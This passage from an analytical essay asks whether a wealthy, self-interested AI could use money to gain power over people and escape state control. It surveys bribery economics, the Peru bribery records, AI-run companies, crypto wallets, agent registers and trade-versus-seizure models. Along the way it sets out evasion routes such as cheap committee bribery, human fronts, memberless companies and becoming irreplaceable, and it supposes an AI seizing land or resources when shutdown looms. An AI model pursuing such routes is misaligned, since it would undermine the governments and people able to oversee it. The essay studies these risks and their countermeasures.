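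Lenders get a narrower kind of control. They can set conditions for a loan and take the borrower to court if she doesn't pay, but their control ends once she pays off the loan or finds another lender. Emerson illustrates his rule with several builders who can borrow from only one lender. That lender has power over all of them, and they will welcome a second lender.

A determined lender can put pressure even on a state. After Argentina stopped paying its debts in 2001, the American hedge fund Elliott Management bought some of the unpaid bonds cheaply, rejected the reduced terms that most creditors accepted, and sued for full payment. In 2012 it got a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship, which Ghana held until an international tribunal ordered its release. American courts later barred Argentina from paying the creditors who had accepted the reduced terms unless it paid Elliott as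 well. In 2016 a new Argentine government paid the fund about $2.4 billion. Elliott made an enormous profit and caused Argentina serious trouble for years, but it needed the courts to get repaid and got nothing beyond repayment.

The owner of a newspaper or television channel decides what it reports but not what people believe, and the audience can leave. When Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, stopped the paper from endorsing a presidential candidate in October 2024, more than 200,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions within days. Leaving is much harder if one owner has bought every channel, because people may not know what they are missing.

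An AI might be able to persuade people without owning any media. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI with 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had around 10,000 canvassing conversations behind them. The canvassers shifted people's opinions by 6.9 percentage points, and AI shifted them by 5.9 points more. In another study, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, AI increased donations by about 21p and the canvassers by less than 7p, a difference of 14.7p (95% confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

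This is a large advantage over experienced professionals, and the money was real. But the participants were donating a small bonus to charity after a written conversation, which is not how canvassers normally work. The result doesn't show that AI could talk people out of their savings or their political loyalties. The participants were also free to leave the conversation, and the workers on RentAHuman and the staff of Andon Market could refuse without losing much, so none of these cases shows an AI with control over people in the sense used here.

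### Bribing a committee

Bribing officials can give the AI power even over people who have never taken its money. A worker who refuses its bribes and job offers still has to obey a law that her legislators took bribes to pass.

One might expect a group to be harder to bribe than one person. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, showed that it can be much cheaper if the briber can reward decisive votes differently from other votes. Suppose a committee has five members, three votes are enough to pass a measure, and each member will lose 10 if it passes. A briber promises each member 11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive and 1 for any other yes vote. A member who works out what to do gets these results:

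| Other members voting yes | Effect of her vote | If she votes yes | If she votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None, the measure fails | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Decisive | −10 + 11 = 1 | 0 |
| 3 or 4 | None, the measure passes | −10 + 1 = −9 | −10 |

Suppose a briber wants a five-member committee to pass a measure by majority vote, and each member would lose $10 if it passed. The briber promises each member $11 for a yes vote that turns out to be decisive and $1 for a yes vote that doesn't. Each member is then $1 better off voting yes, whatever the others do, so all five vote yes. The measure would have passed without any one of them, so no vote is decisive and nobody gets the $11. The briber pays $5 in total and the members lose $50. Offering one cent instead of $1 would also work, and the briber would then pay only five cents. If a single member could decide alone, the briber would have to pay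 that member more than $10.

The members have to believe that the briber would pay the 11. If exactly three of them voted yes, all three votes would be decisive and she would owe 33. A large fortune would therefore be useful to her even if she spent almost none of it. She also has to know how each member voted. An AI with a lot of money and a record of keeping its promises might easily convince the members that it would pay, but whether it could find out how they voted depends on the committee's rules.

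Promising each other to vote no would not protect the members, because each would still gain 1 by breaking the promise. A binding agreement would protect them, for example one that made anyone who voted yes pay the others a large fine. Dal Bó suggests in the 2004 version of the paper that political parties may do something similar by disciplining their members.

Secret ballots make the bribe more expensive, because the briber can pay only according to the result and has to compensate three members in full, which costs about 30. She also has to pay about 30 if votes are public but she can offer only a flat price for each yes vote. If the measure needs all five votes, every vote is decisive and she has to pay about 50. Dal Bó also considers a committee that can switch to unanimity after hearing the offers. The bribe then costs about 10 if all five members have to agree to the switch, 30 if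 three do, and 50 if any one member can insist on it. But a committee in which any member can insist on unanimity might never decide anything.

Legislators usually vote in public, which can protect them from bribery if their voters are well informed and punish bad votes. Suppose a public yes vote would also reduce each committee member's chances of re-election, a loss the member values at 20. The briber would then have to pay about 90. If that loss were only 2, she would have to pay about 10. For general elections, Dal Bó recommends secret ballots, because ordinary voters don't answer to anyone else for their votes.

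A briber can get round this protection by promising benefits to the legislators' voters instead of the legislators. Dal Bó is thinking of governments, which can fund local projects, but a very rich AI could offer every district a factory or a hospital on similar terms. Voters might then be annoyed with a legislator who refused.

### Bribes in Peru and donations in the United States

The model shows how cheap bribery could be, and Peru has a rare record of what it cost in practice. In the 1990s the head of the secret police, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed politicians, judges and the media, and kept receipts, contracts and videotapes. In *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), the economists McMillan and Zoido used these records to list what he paid.

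Most of the politicians got between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, and a majority in Congress cost less than $300,000 a month. The judges cost about $250,000 a month, though this figure is partly a guess because the records are incomplete. The television channels cost more than $3 million a month, including $1.5 million for the largest. The total was roughly $40 million a year. The hypothetical AI that makes $9 billion a year from share trading would earn that in two trading days.

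Montesinos could buy Congress cheaply because he needed only some of its members. Fujimori's party had won 51 of the 120 seats in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change sides. That was two more than he needed, so none of them could demand a high price by threatening to go back. But a single popular television channel could ruin the scheme by reporting what he was doing, so he had to pay all of the widely watched channels, and each owner could bargain hard.

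Montesinos got detailed obedience for his money. For $500,000 a month, Channel 2 agreed to let him see each day's news before it went out and to broadcast nothing about politics without his written approval. Because no court was likely to enforce such a contract, he paid people in monthly instalments, which they would lose if they disobeyed, and filmed them taking the money.

But he had much more than money. He tapped telephones and controlled military promotions. By 1997 nearly three-quarters of judges had only provisional posts, so the government could dismiss them. When Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, turned against the regime, the government took away his citizenship and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to other shareholders. Ivcher later said he had already refused a $19 million bribe. Much of the bribe money also came from the state budget. Peru is therefore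 good evidence of what someone who already runs a secret police force can do with bribes, but much weaker evidence of what a rich outsider could do.

The system collapsed because of Channel N, a cable station with only tens of thousands of subscribers that Montesinos had not bribed. In September 2000 it repeatedly showed a stolen videotape of him paying an opposition congressman $15,000. Other channels followed, and the government soon fell. Exposure does not always bring down a leader. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, survived the release of recordings of him that same year. In Peru, the economy was already weak and a rigged election had brought people onto the streets.

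Evidence from the United States suggests that money buys much less. *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) takes up a puzzle that the economist Gordon Tullock raised in 1972, which is why companies spend so little on influencing government decisions that are worth hundreds of billions of dollars to them. In the 2000 election cycle, candidates and parties raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion a year. Most of the money came from about 21 million individuals, who gave an average of about $115 each. Companies can give through political action committees, which collect donations from their managers, but 40% of the 500 largest companies didn't have one. When these committees gave to a candidate, they gave $1,700 on average, below the legal limit of $10,000.

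One explanation is that politicians can be bought for very little. Ansolabehere and colleagues cite an estimate that $192,000 in contributions from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. They argue that if such returns were typical, other companies would have rushed to make similar contributions, but most didn't. They make the same objection to models like Dal Bó's, which assume that nobody else will offer the politicians money. Dal Bó accepts that bribery stops being nearly free when a second briber is already active, but replies that it can remain nearly free if becoming a briber costs something.

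Ansolabehere and colleagues think political donations buy little influence. In the nearly 40 studies they reviewed, about three-quarters of the tests found that contributions had no significant effect on legislators' votes, or had the opposite of the expected effect. They also analysed how members of the House of Representatives voted between 1978 and 1994 on bills that mattered to the United States Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from companies was associated with a change of at most two points in a member's voting score, on a 100-point scale, while a change of party was associated with more than 30. When they looked only at how each legislator's voting changed over time, the effect of money disappeared. They think most people donate for much the same reasons they give to charity. Even top executives gave only about 0.05% of their pay to politics,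 close to the national average.

The American data on votes don't show whether a donor got a clause reworded or kept a proposal from reaching a vote. The study also predates the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which allowed companies to spend as much as they like on independent election advertising.

Even so, the American and Peruvian findings are compatible. Montesinos paid for specific acts, in secret, and had already silenced most of the people who might have exposed him. American donors give limited sums in public, to politicians who have many other donors and mainly need votes. By Emerson's rule, such politicians depend very little on any one donor.

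A rich AI could try to change that by becoming a donor politicians couldn't do without. The whole 2000 election cost a third of what the hypothetical trading AI makes in a year, so the AI could afford to outspend everyone else. We can't tell from studies of $1,700 gifts what would happen then. But spending on that scale would be hard to hide, and it would give rival donors, journalists and voters a reason to organise against the AI.

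## Whether law and the state could stop it

An AI that outspent every other donor would also give the government a reason to take its money. Most wealth is a claim that someone else must honour. A bank balance is a bank's promise to pay, a share gives its owner rights that a court will enforce, and a landlord keeps her building because the police will remove intruders. Whoever commands the banks, courts and police can cancel these claims. If this is right, an AI could not use its money to escape the state's control, because the money would keep its value only as long as the state allowed.

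States have blocked access to very large sums. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half of the total. Russia could not get the money back, but it continued the war because it had its own army, its own currency and oil that other countries still wanted to buy.

In 2016, India's government cancelled the country's two highest-value banknotes overnight. They made up 86% of its cash by value. One aim was to wipe out money that people had hidden from the tax authorities. But the government did not know whose money that was, and people had several weeks to pay their old notes into a bank. More than 99% of the notes came back, so very little hidden money disappeared.

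### What the state has to know

A government has several tools against a private fortune, and each needs different information.

| Tool | What it does | What the state has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Stops the owner from moving or spending money | Which accounts belong to the owner, before the money moves |
| Taxation | Takes part of the owner's income or wealth | How much the owner earns or has, and where |
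| Antitrust action | Blocks mergers or breaks up a dominant firm | Which firms act together, and how they treat competitors |
| Licensing | Keeps unapproved firms out of a business | Who really runs the applicant |
| Expropriation | Transfers assets to the state | Where the assets are, and how to run them |

Freezing an account is the fastest option, since a bank can block it within minutes of getting an order. This fails if the money has already gone or the account is in the name of a company that nobody connects with the AI.

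Taxation can slow a fortune's growth without stopping it. Suppose an AI's assets earn a return r, the government taxes this income at a rate t, and the world's wealth grows at a rate g. If the AI reinvests everything, its share of the world's wealth keeps rising unless

t ≥ 1 − g/r

If an AI's assets earn 20% a year and the world's wealth grows by 5%, a tax on its profits has to be at least 75% to stop its share of that wealth from growing. At a more ordinary rate of 25%, its share would still grow from 1% to half in about 43 years, compared with 29 years without the tax. In practice, its returns would probably fall long before then, because it would run out of good investments.

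Antitrust action is slow, and it targets firms rather than their owners' wealth. American law allows a firm to win a monopoly with a better product, so the government has to show that the firm kept competitors out unfairly. The case against Standard Oil began in 1906 and ended in 1911 with the company's break-up. John D. Rockefeller kept his shares in the pieces and grew even richer as they rose in value. Breaking up an AI's company might achieve still less if copies of the same AI went on running all the pieces.

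Licensing lets the state refuse a business before any harm occurs. Banks, drug makers, power companies and broadcasters generally need licences, and these are some of the businesses that would give an AI the most leverage. However, officials usually check the people named on an application, who may not be the ones making the decisions.

Governments often don't know who owns a company. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, note that someone forming a limited liability company (LLC) in Delaware does not have to disclose who owns it. Congress passed a law requiring companies to report their real owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

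### Human owners and companies without them

An AI can't own a house, sign a contract or sue anyone in its own name, because the law does not treat it as a person. The simplest way round this is for a human to own the assets while the AI decides what to do with them.

Commercial products already work like this. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched an account for AI agents, which Riley (2026) describes in *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money*. After a user connects her Coinbase account and sets a spending limit, the agent can trade and pay for services. She can ask it for a single recommendation or let it run a strategy. Either way, the money is legally hers and the authorities know whom to question.

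An AI that relied on such an owner would be vulnerable, since she could withdraw the money or go to the police, but she might not want to if the AI was making her rich. In Tegmark's story, the people who fronted for the Omega Team's shell companies did not know whom they were working for.

Some lawyers think a company could do without a human owner. The law professor Shawn Bayern proposed the idea in 2014 and later argued that American LLC laws appear to allow "memberless" companies, whose actions depend entirely on an agreement or an algorithm (Bayern 2016). A founder would write an operating agreement that required the company to follow a program's decisions, and then give up her membership. As a legal person, the company would own the assets, and the program would control the company.

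An LLC without members may not work everywhere. Under a model law that many American states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member, and lawyers disagree about whether its operating agreement can override this. Ordinary corporations are less promising, since Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires their directors to be human.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019) suggests that the dispute about memberless companies hardly matters, because one cooperative human would be enough to keep the company valid and a contract could prevent her from changing its rules. An LLC could even have thousands of members who were powerless because they could act only unanimously. The post also points out that courts normally apply the law of the place where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so if one jurisdiction allows companies run by software,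 others will tend to recognise them.

In his 2018 article *Algorithmic Entities*, the law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted much of Bayern's legal reasoning and was alarmed by it. He argued that companies with no human controllers would make AI considerably more dangerous. Their greatest advantage would be in crime, because there would be nobody to imprison. An algorithm could also do business and build up wealth under a company's name without revealing that it was an algorithm. Governments could not easily respond, because they often don't know who controls the companies on their registers, and a company can move to a more tolerant jurisdiction. LoPucki wanted to ban algorithms from running businesses.

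LoPucki's worry about punishment also applies to companies with human beneficiaries who have nothing to lose. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic's idea for an AI-run LLC that would invent things and license some of them. The company could set up a trust for homeless and poor people with no other assets. The clinic's aims seem charitable, but anyone who won a lawsuit against these beneficiaries would have little to collect.

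### Laws that deny AI legal personhood

Several American states have barred AI from being a legal person. Idaho's law dates from July 2022, according to the law firm Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. Utah and North Dakota have passed similar measures, according to *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, by the American news outlet SAN. Tennessee followed in April 2026. Its law excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the word "person" in the state's code, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. When the Tennessee House Republican Caucus (2026) announced the bill in January, it gave as one reason that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

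Ohio's bill is stricter but has made less progress. Legislative lawyer Austin Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025) explains that it would prohibit an AI from owning property, holding a leadership position in a business, or marrying. The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page, and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it since. Missouri legislators introduced a similar ban on AIs owning property and holding corporate roles, according to Fox News. In Oklahoma, a simpler personhood bill had passed the House and a Senate committee by 20 April, JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reported.

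The laws in force would do little to stop a rich AI. Bayern's scheme does not need the AI to be a legal person, because the company already is one and remains one when software runs it. Arbel and colleagues note that Tennessee even has a separate law recognising organisations that govern themselves through an algorithm. Ohio's ban on AI leadership is closer to what LoPucki wanted, but an AI could still run a company in practice while a human signed whatever it recommended. To prove a breach, the state would have to show that this human never really made the decisions.

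In May 2026 a company called ClawBank claimed that its AI agent had formed a company in Ohio. No independent check of this claim seems to have been published. Even if it is true, filling in a registration form is a modest achievement, and a human may still control the company. A new American company normally needs a tax number, for example, and the tax authority requires the application to name a human who controls the company.

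European lawmakers have been similarly reluctant. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons", but the European Union later dropped the proposal. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, cites this when discussing the legal scholar Baeyaert's argument that AI should have limited recognition in particular fields, while humans remain ultimately liable.

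### Digital wallets

A cryptocurrency wallet lets an AI hold money without owning it in law. The wallet has a private key, a secret number used to authorise payments. The network checks the key, not the holder's identity, so software with the key can spend the money. Wu (2026), of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that regulators wrote the rules for cryptocurrency without software like this in mind.

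*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest review of the subject. The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group based at several universities, published it in June 2026. The review identifies several features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI: payments are irreversible, and anybody can open an account and transfer funds without registering. AI agents could therefore make payments without the human account holder that ordinary finance requires. The review also warns that combining AI with decentralised computing might produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". A blockchain runs on many independent computers and is designed to keep working even if some of their operators try to block a user. Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade.

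Allen and colleagues leave open how realistic this danger is, and they think AI and cryptocurrency are still in the very early stages of combining. They also note that many cryptocurrency projects are decentralised only in name. Someone still runs the servers, and a court can order that person to switch them off. According to The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, researchers surveyed more than 1,900 projects for a separate paper from the same initiative and found that most platforms for AI-agent trading showed no clear evidence that any agent was trading on its own. The platforms' tokens had a combined value of more than $3 billion, so their owners had a strong reason to exaggerate what the agents could do.

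The state also has more control over digital money than people often assume. Coinbase prefers its agents to pay in stablecoins, which are tokens whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually a dollar. Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest stablecoins, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet and have done so at the request of the authorities. Nobody can freeze Bitcoin in this way, but police can seize the key needed to spend it. In 2022 the American Justice Department recovered about 94,000 bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, after investigators found the keys in a suspect's online storage.

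A crypto wallet is also of limited use for buying control over people. An AI could use it to pay freelancers, buy data or rent computers from anyone willing to accept the tokens. But to buy a power station or a television channel, it would need a legal person to own the asset, and the state could then intervene through registration, licensing and the courts.

### A register of AI-run companies

All of these tools depend on someone knowing which AI did what. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises work by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, who note that there is no system for identifying and registering AI agents. They describe two ways to make someone answerable for an agent. The law could tie the agent to a responsible human or make it a legal person with its own assets to pay damages.

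The proposal in *How to Count AIs* combines elements of both. The paper starts with a story about a user who lets Claude speed up her internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself. The copies consult a network service that uses another company's model, and they employ some small, cheap agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. By then some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which of the others was responsible.

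Arbel and colleagues would require AI agents that act in public to do so through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. Humans would own the company and have to disclose their ownership, while AIs ran it. The company could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The AI in charge would have a master key and could issue more limited keys to other agents, such as one that allowed purchases of up to $100. Every action would carry a digital signature, which the other party could check against a public register in a fraction of a second. An investigator could trace a payment to the key that authorised it, then to the company and its owner. Shops and other businesses would see only that the company's credentials were valid, much as they see that a credit card works.

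Arbel and colleagues argue that tracing the owner is not enough, because owners cannot watch everything their agents do. They would make the company itself pay for its AIs' misconduct. Damages would take money and computing power from an AI, so it would have a reason to behave whether or not it cared about the law. In their view, courts can use the same need for resources that Omohundro saw as a reason for fear.

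The register would help only if AIs had to use it. Money launderers would willingly deal with an anonymous agent, as would people who would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues therefore want penalties for businesses that fail to check an agent's credentials, similar to the rules that make banks check their customers. LoPucki fears that companies would move abroad, but Arbel and colleagues answer that the United States could refuse to let unregistered agents sell to its customers or rent its computers. This seems plausible for companies that need American customers, but less so for an AI that could get computing power from a welcoming government.

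A more basic objection is that successful A-corps would grow rich, and AIs might come to control much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to somebody anyway, perhaps to the few companies that develop AI. Governments could tax A-corps heavily and share out the money. Voters could keep A-corps out of critical industries, or allow them to grow only if they had a good record. If an A-corp turned out to have bad aims, a court could confiscate its assets and close it down. Arbel and colleagues also hope that AIs with lawful property would have less reason to rebel.

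These replies hold only if the government would still be able and willing to act when it needed to. Officials could learn from the register that AI-run companies owned half of the country's power stations and still do nothing, because they had taken bribes or feared blackouts. A company's human owners could also restrain its AIs by taking its profits or shutting it down, but they would have the most to lose from doing so.

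### Yukos, Ant Group and the East India Company

Russia's treatment of Mikhail Khodorkovsky is some evidence that a state can take a rich person's business when it knows exactly who he is and decides to act. In 2003 Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia, and his company, Yukos, produced about a fifth of the country's oil. He gave money to opposition parties and complained to President Putin in person about official corruption. That October, armed agents arrested him on his plane. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos, and in December 2004 the government auctioned its main production business to an almost unknown company, which Rosneft, the state oil company, bought within days.

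Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. In 2014 an international tribunal decided that Russia had mainly wanted to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect taxes. It awarded the main shareholders about $50 billion, which Russia has refused to pay. Khodorkovsky's money had given him political influence but no soldiers. He could not move his oil wells, and Rosneft could run them just as well as Yukos had.

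The Chinese government subdued Ant Group without taking it over. Ant owned Alipay, a payment app with about a billion users, and arranged loans that banks mostly funded. In October 2020 its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Ant was about to sell shares in the largest stock-market launch in history, which would have valued it at more than $310 billion. Regulators summoned Ma on 2 November and published draft rules that would make online lenders put up far more of their own money. The Shanghai exchange suspended the launch the next day.

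Ant then had to restructure under closer supervision. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and the company paid a fine of almost $1 billion that July. It offered to buy back some of its shares at a price that valued the company at about $79 billion, a quarter of what investors had expected. People could use Alipay throughout.

The British East India Company is the main case on the other side. It began in 1600 as a trading company, and for more than a century it depended on the permission of Indian rulers. But it also had forts and soldiers. In 1757 its commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, plotted with the ruler's own general and Bengal's richest bankers. At Plassey, about 3,000 company troops defeated an army many times larger, most of which never fought. In 1765, after another company victory, the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces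 in return for a promised 2.6 million rupees a year.

The company used the taxes to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000, larger than those of many European states. Besides money, it had needed the treachery of local elites, and it was helped by India's rulers fighting one another. But once it paid the soldiers and collected the taxes itself, local rulers could no longer take away its wealth by withdrawing a permit.

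In Britain, however, the company remained a legal creation of Parliament. It nearly went bankrupt in the early 1770s and had to ask the government for a loan, which let Parliament start regulating it. Parliament later put a government board in charge of its policy in India, and took away its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833. After the great rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory, army and administration. So a state did subdue the company, but about a century after Plassey, and Indians did not regain their independence.

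### When a state can win

The cases differ in who paid the armed men, what force the owner had, and how badly the state needed the owner.

| Case | Who paid the enforcers | Owner's own force | Did the state need the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos in Russia | The state | None that mattered | No, a state company could produce the oil |
| Ant Group in China | The state | None | Only partly, since the service could run under new rules |
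| East India Company in Bengal | Increasingly the company | A large army | Yes, the emperor needed its yearly payment |
| East India Company in Britain | The state | A large army, but in India | Less and less, since the Crown could take over its staff and soldiers |

Three companies are too few to establish a general rule, and Russia and China are weak evidence about countries with independent courts. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it. An AI whose companies had broken no law could also challenge a seizure in court, with excellent lawyers. A democratic government might first have to pass a new law, which would give the AI time to lobby, move its assets or make itself harder to replace.

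On the first two conditions, a rich AI today would be more like Yukos than the East India Company. Governments pay their own police and soldiers, and most forbid private armies. To change this, an AI would have to bribe a large part of the security forces, or build a force of its own that the state did not notice or did not dare to confront. An AI with its own army would no longer be relying on money alone. Russia came close to a confrontation with a private army in June 2023, when Wagner, which the state had funded, took over a military headquarters and advanced towards Moscow. The government made a deal with Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, within a day, and he died in a plane crash two months later.

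Dependence on the owner's output is where an AI could differ most from Khodorkovsky. Suppose a company makes a profit P, the tax rate is t, and a fraction s of the profit would survive if the state seized the company. The state gets tP if it leaves the company alone and sP if it seizes it, so seizure brings in more money only if

s > t

For an oil company, s may be close to 1, because new managers can pump oil from the same wells. For a company whose only valuable asset is an AI that designs medicines, s might be close to 0 if the AI refused to cooperate or nobody else could run it. At a tax rate of 25%, a government that seized such a company would give up tax revenue equal to a quarter of the company's profits and get almost nothing in return.

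China acted against Ant even though investors lost a fortune, and a government that feared losing power might accept an enormous financial loss. Acting would be much harder if it meant that hospitals and power grids would stop working. The state would still have the legal authority and the soldiers to seize the company, but the AI could do severe harm if the state used them.

Governments can reduce this cost in advance. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American regulators have required the largest banks to file plans, known as "living wills", for how they could fail without bringing down the financial system. A similar rule could require every essential AI-run company to show that humans or a competing AI could take over its plants at short notice, and to practise the handover. This would raise s, but customers would have to pay for staff and equipment that were idle most of the time. Governments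 would also have to introduce the rule while some people still knew how to run the plants.

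## Whether a stronger AI would trade with people or take from them

If governments fail to act and a self-interested AI becomes strong enough to get its way, it still has to choose between buying what it wants from people and taking it. Taking would spare it from paying, but people may fight to keep what they have, and those who have lost everything produce little more to take. The choice depends largely on how much people's work is worth to the AI compared with what it could do with their land, energy and machines.

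### Comparative advantage

An AI that is better than people at everything could still have a reason to trade with them, by an argument that the economist David Ricardo made in 1817. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 widgets or 100 meals, while a person can make 1 widget or 2 meals. The AI gives up one widget for each meal it makes, but the person gives up only half a widget. Because she gives up less, she has a comparative advantage in meals.

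Suppose they agree on a price of three-quarters of a widget per meal. The person makes 2 meals in an hour and sells them for 1.5 widgets, whereas she could have made only 1 widget in that time. Buying the meals saves the AI the 72 seconds it would have needed to make them, which is enough time to make 2 widgets. It pays 1.5 widgets for the meals, so it gains half a widget.

The AI won't trade more than 1 widget for a meal, because it can make a meal in the time it takes to make a widget. So the person, who makes 2 meals an hour, can earn at most 2 widgets an hour, and this limit stays the same if the AI becomes a thousand times faster at making both. She could earn more if the AI improved faster at widgets than at meals. If it could make 1,000 widgets or 100 meals an hour, it would trade up to 10 widgets for a meal, and she could earn up to 20 widgets an hour.

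The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that something like this could make people rich. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they imagine an AI that wants only to find prime numbers. Any chip it uses to steer a repair robot is one it can't use to find primes. People don't need AI chips to live, so the AI might pay them handsomely to look after its servers, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine.

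They acknowledge that the argument fails if the AI is short of energy rather than chips. People need energy too, and the AI could do the same work with less of it than people use. It would then have a strong reason to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A shortage of chips might also be temporary. An AI that valued chips so highly would build more chip factories until it ran short of something people also need, such as energy or land.

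### The land a person lives on

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. In *The Sun Is Big, but Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight*, he responds to people who think superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, giving up less than a billionth of its income. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would refuse to give.

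People could offer to pay for the sunlight with their work. But as Yudkowsky points out, Ricardo's theorem does not imply that they could produce more with it than a superintelligence could. In the example above, the person's work is worth at most 2 widgets an hour to the AI, even if it pays her nothing. If the AI could use the land and energy that keep her alive to make 5 widgets an hour, it would gain more by taking them than by trading with her. The theorem assumes that both sides go on living and working, so it can't be used to show that they will.

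*Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, discusses one of his examples. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A horse could still pull a cart in 1960, but its work was rarely worth the cost of keeping it.

The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Covered with solar panels, that much land would generate about 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool roughly ten advanced AI chips. By this rough estimate, if an AI had no cheaper source of energy, a person would have to be more useful to it than those ten chips for it to gain more from trading than from taking the land.

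Yudkowsky's other example is the European conquest of the Americas, where Europeans often wanted the inhabitants' land more than their work. Canada's history fits this fairly well. For about two centuries, the Hudson's Bay Company bought furs from Indigenous trappers and left them most of the land, because it needed their skills. After the company gave up its territory in 1870, farmers arrived who wanted the land, and within a few decades they had most of the best land.

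### Trading with ants

A blunter objection to the idea of trade is that people don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), founder of the research group AI Impacts, replied to it in *We Don't Trade with Ants*. She thinks ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning pipes or finding leaks inside walls. A colony of a million ants would eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, and she guesses that $5 would hire it. For that, the colony could probably keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, whereas a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

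In her view, the deal fails only because nobody can explain it to the ants. An AI could explain its offers to people, so the comparison doesn't hold. She accepts that there is also a less comforting difference, which is that ants can do things people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything people do.

Being able to communicate with a stronger party isn't enough to get a fair price for your work. A shepherd can tell a sheepdog what to do and reward it afterwards, but he owns the dog and decides whether it will breed. The dog gets food and some affection, however much money it makes for the farm. An AI that could give people clear instructions might likewise control them more easily.

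Grace's point that people could offer to get out of the way is harder to dismiss. If ants understood an offer, they could leave a house in return for a plate of honey, which would be better than poison for both them and the people living there. People with nothing else to sell could still sell their cooperation, as long as removing them by force had some downside for the AI.

### When taking pays more

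A simple formula puts the cost of force together with the value of trade. Suppose trade with people is worth T to the AI every year, starting now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the AI puts on getting something next year compared with getting it today. If trade goes on forever, its total value is

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

Taking people's property brings in R once and costs C, so the AI takes it if

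R − C > T/(1 − δ)

Suppose T is 2 and R − C is 50. If δ is 0.95, trade is worth 40, so the AI takes. If δ is 0.97, trade is worth about 67, so the AI trades. The two options are equally good when δ is 0.96, so a small difference in patience can determine whether the AI trades or takes.

An AI can also have a low δ because it thinks people might shut it down. If it expects a 5% chance each year of being shut down for good, its δ can't be above 0.95, however much it cares about the future. Threatening to replace an AI may therefore make it more likely to take what it can now.

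The formula assumes that trade is worth the same every year, that taking is certain to work and ends trade for good, and that the AI cares only about its own gain. A risk of failure would make taking less attractive. Suppose R is 100 and C is 50. A one-in-ten chance of getting nothing lowers the expected gain from 50 to 40, and an AI with a δ of 0.95 no longer prefers taking.

The formula also treats R as a single haul, which is reasonable for a warehouse full of goods but wrong for land. If the land yields r a year, then R is r/(1 − δ), and the AI takes it if

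r − T > C(1 − δ)

Suppose the land yields 5 a year, trade is still worth 2 a year, and C is 50. If δ is 0.9, taking the land brings a net gain of 0 and trade is worth 20, so the AI trades. If δ is 0.97, taking is worth about 117 and trade about 67, so the AI takes. A patient AI gives more weight to the later years in which it recovers what it loses in a fight, so a sufficiently patient one will take the land whenever it yields more than trade. Patience therefore protects people only if the AI can't get more from their land than from trading with them.

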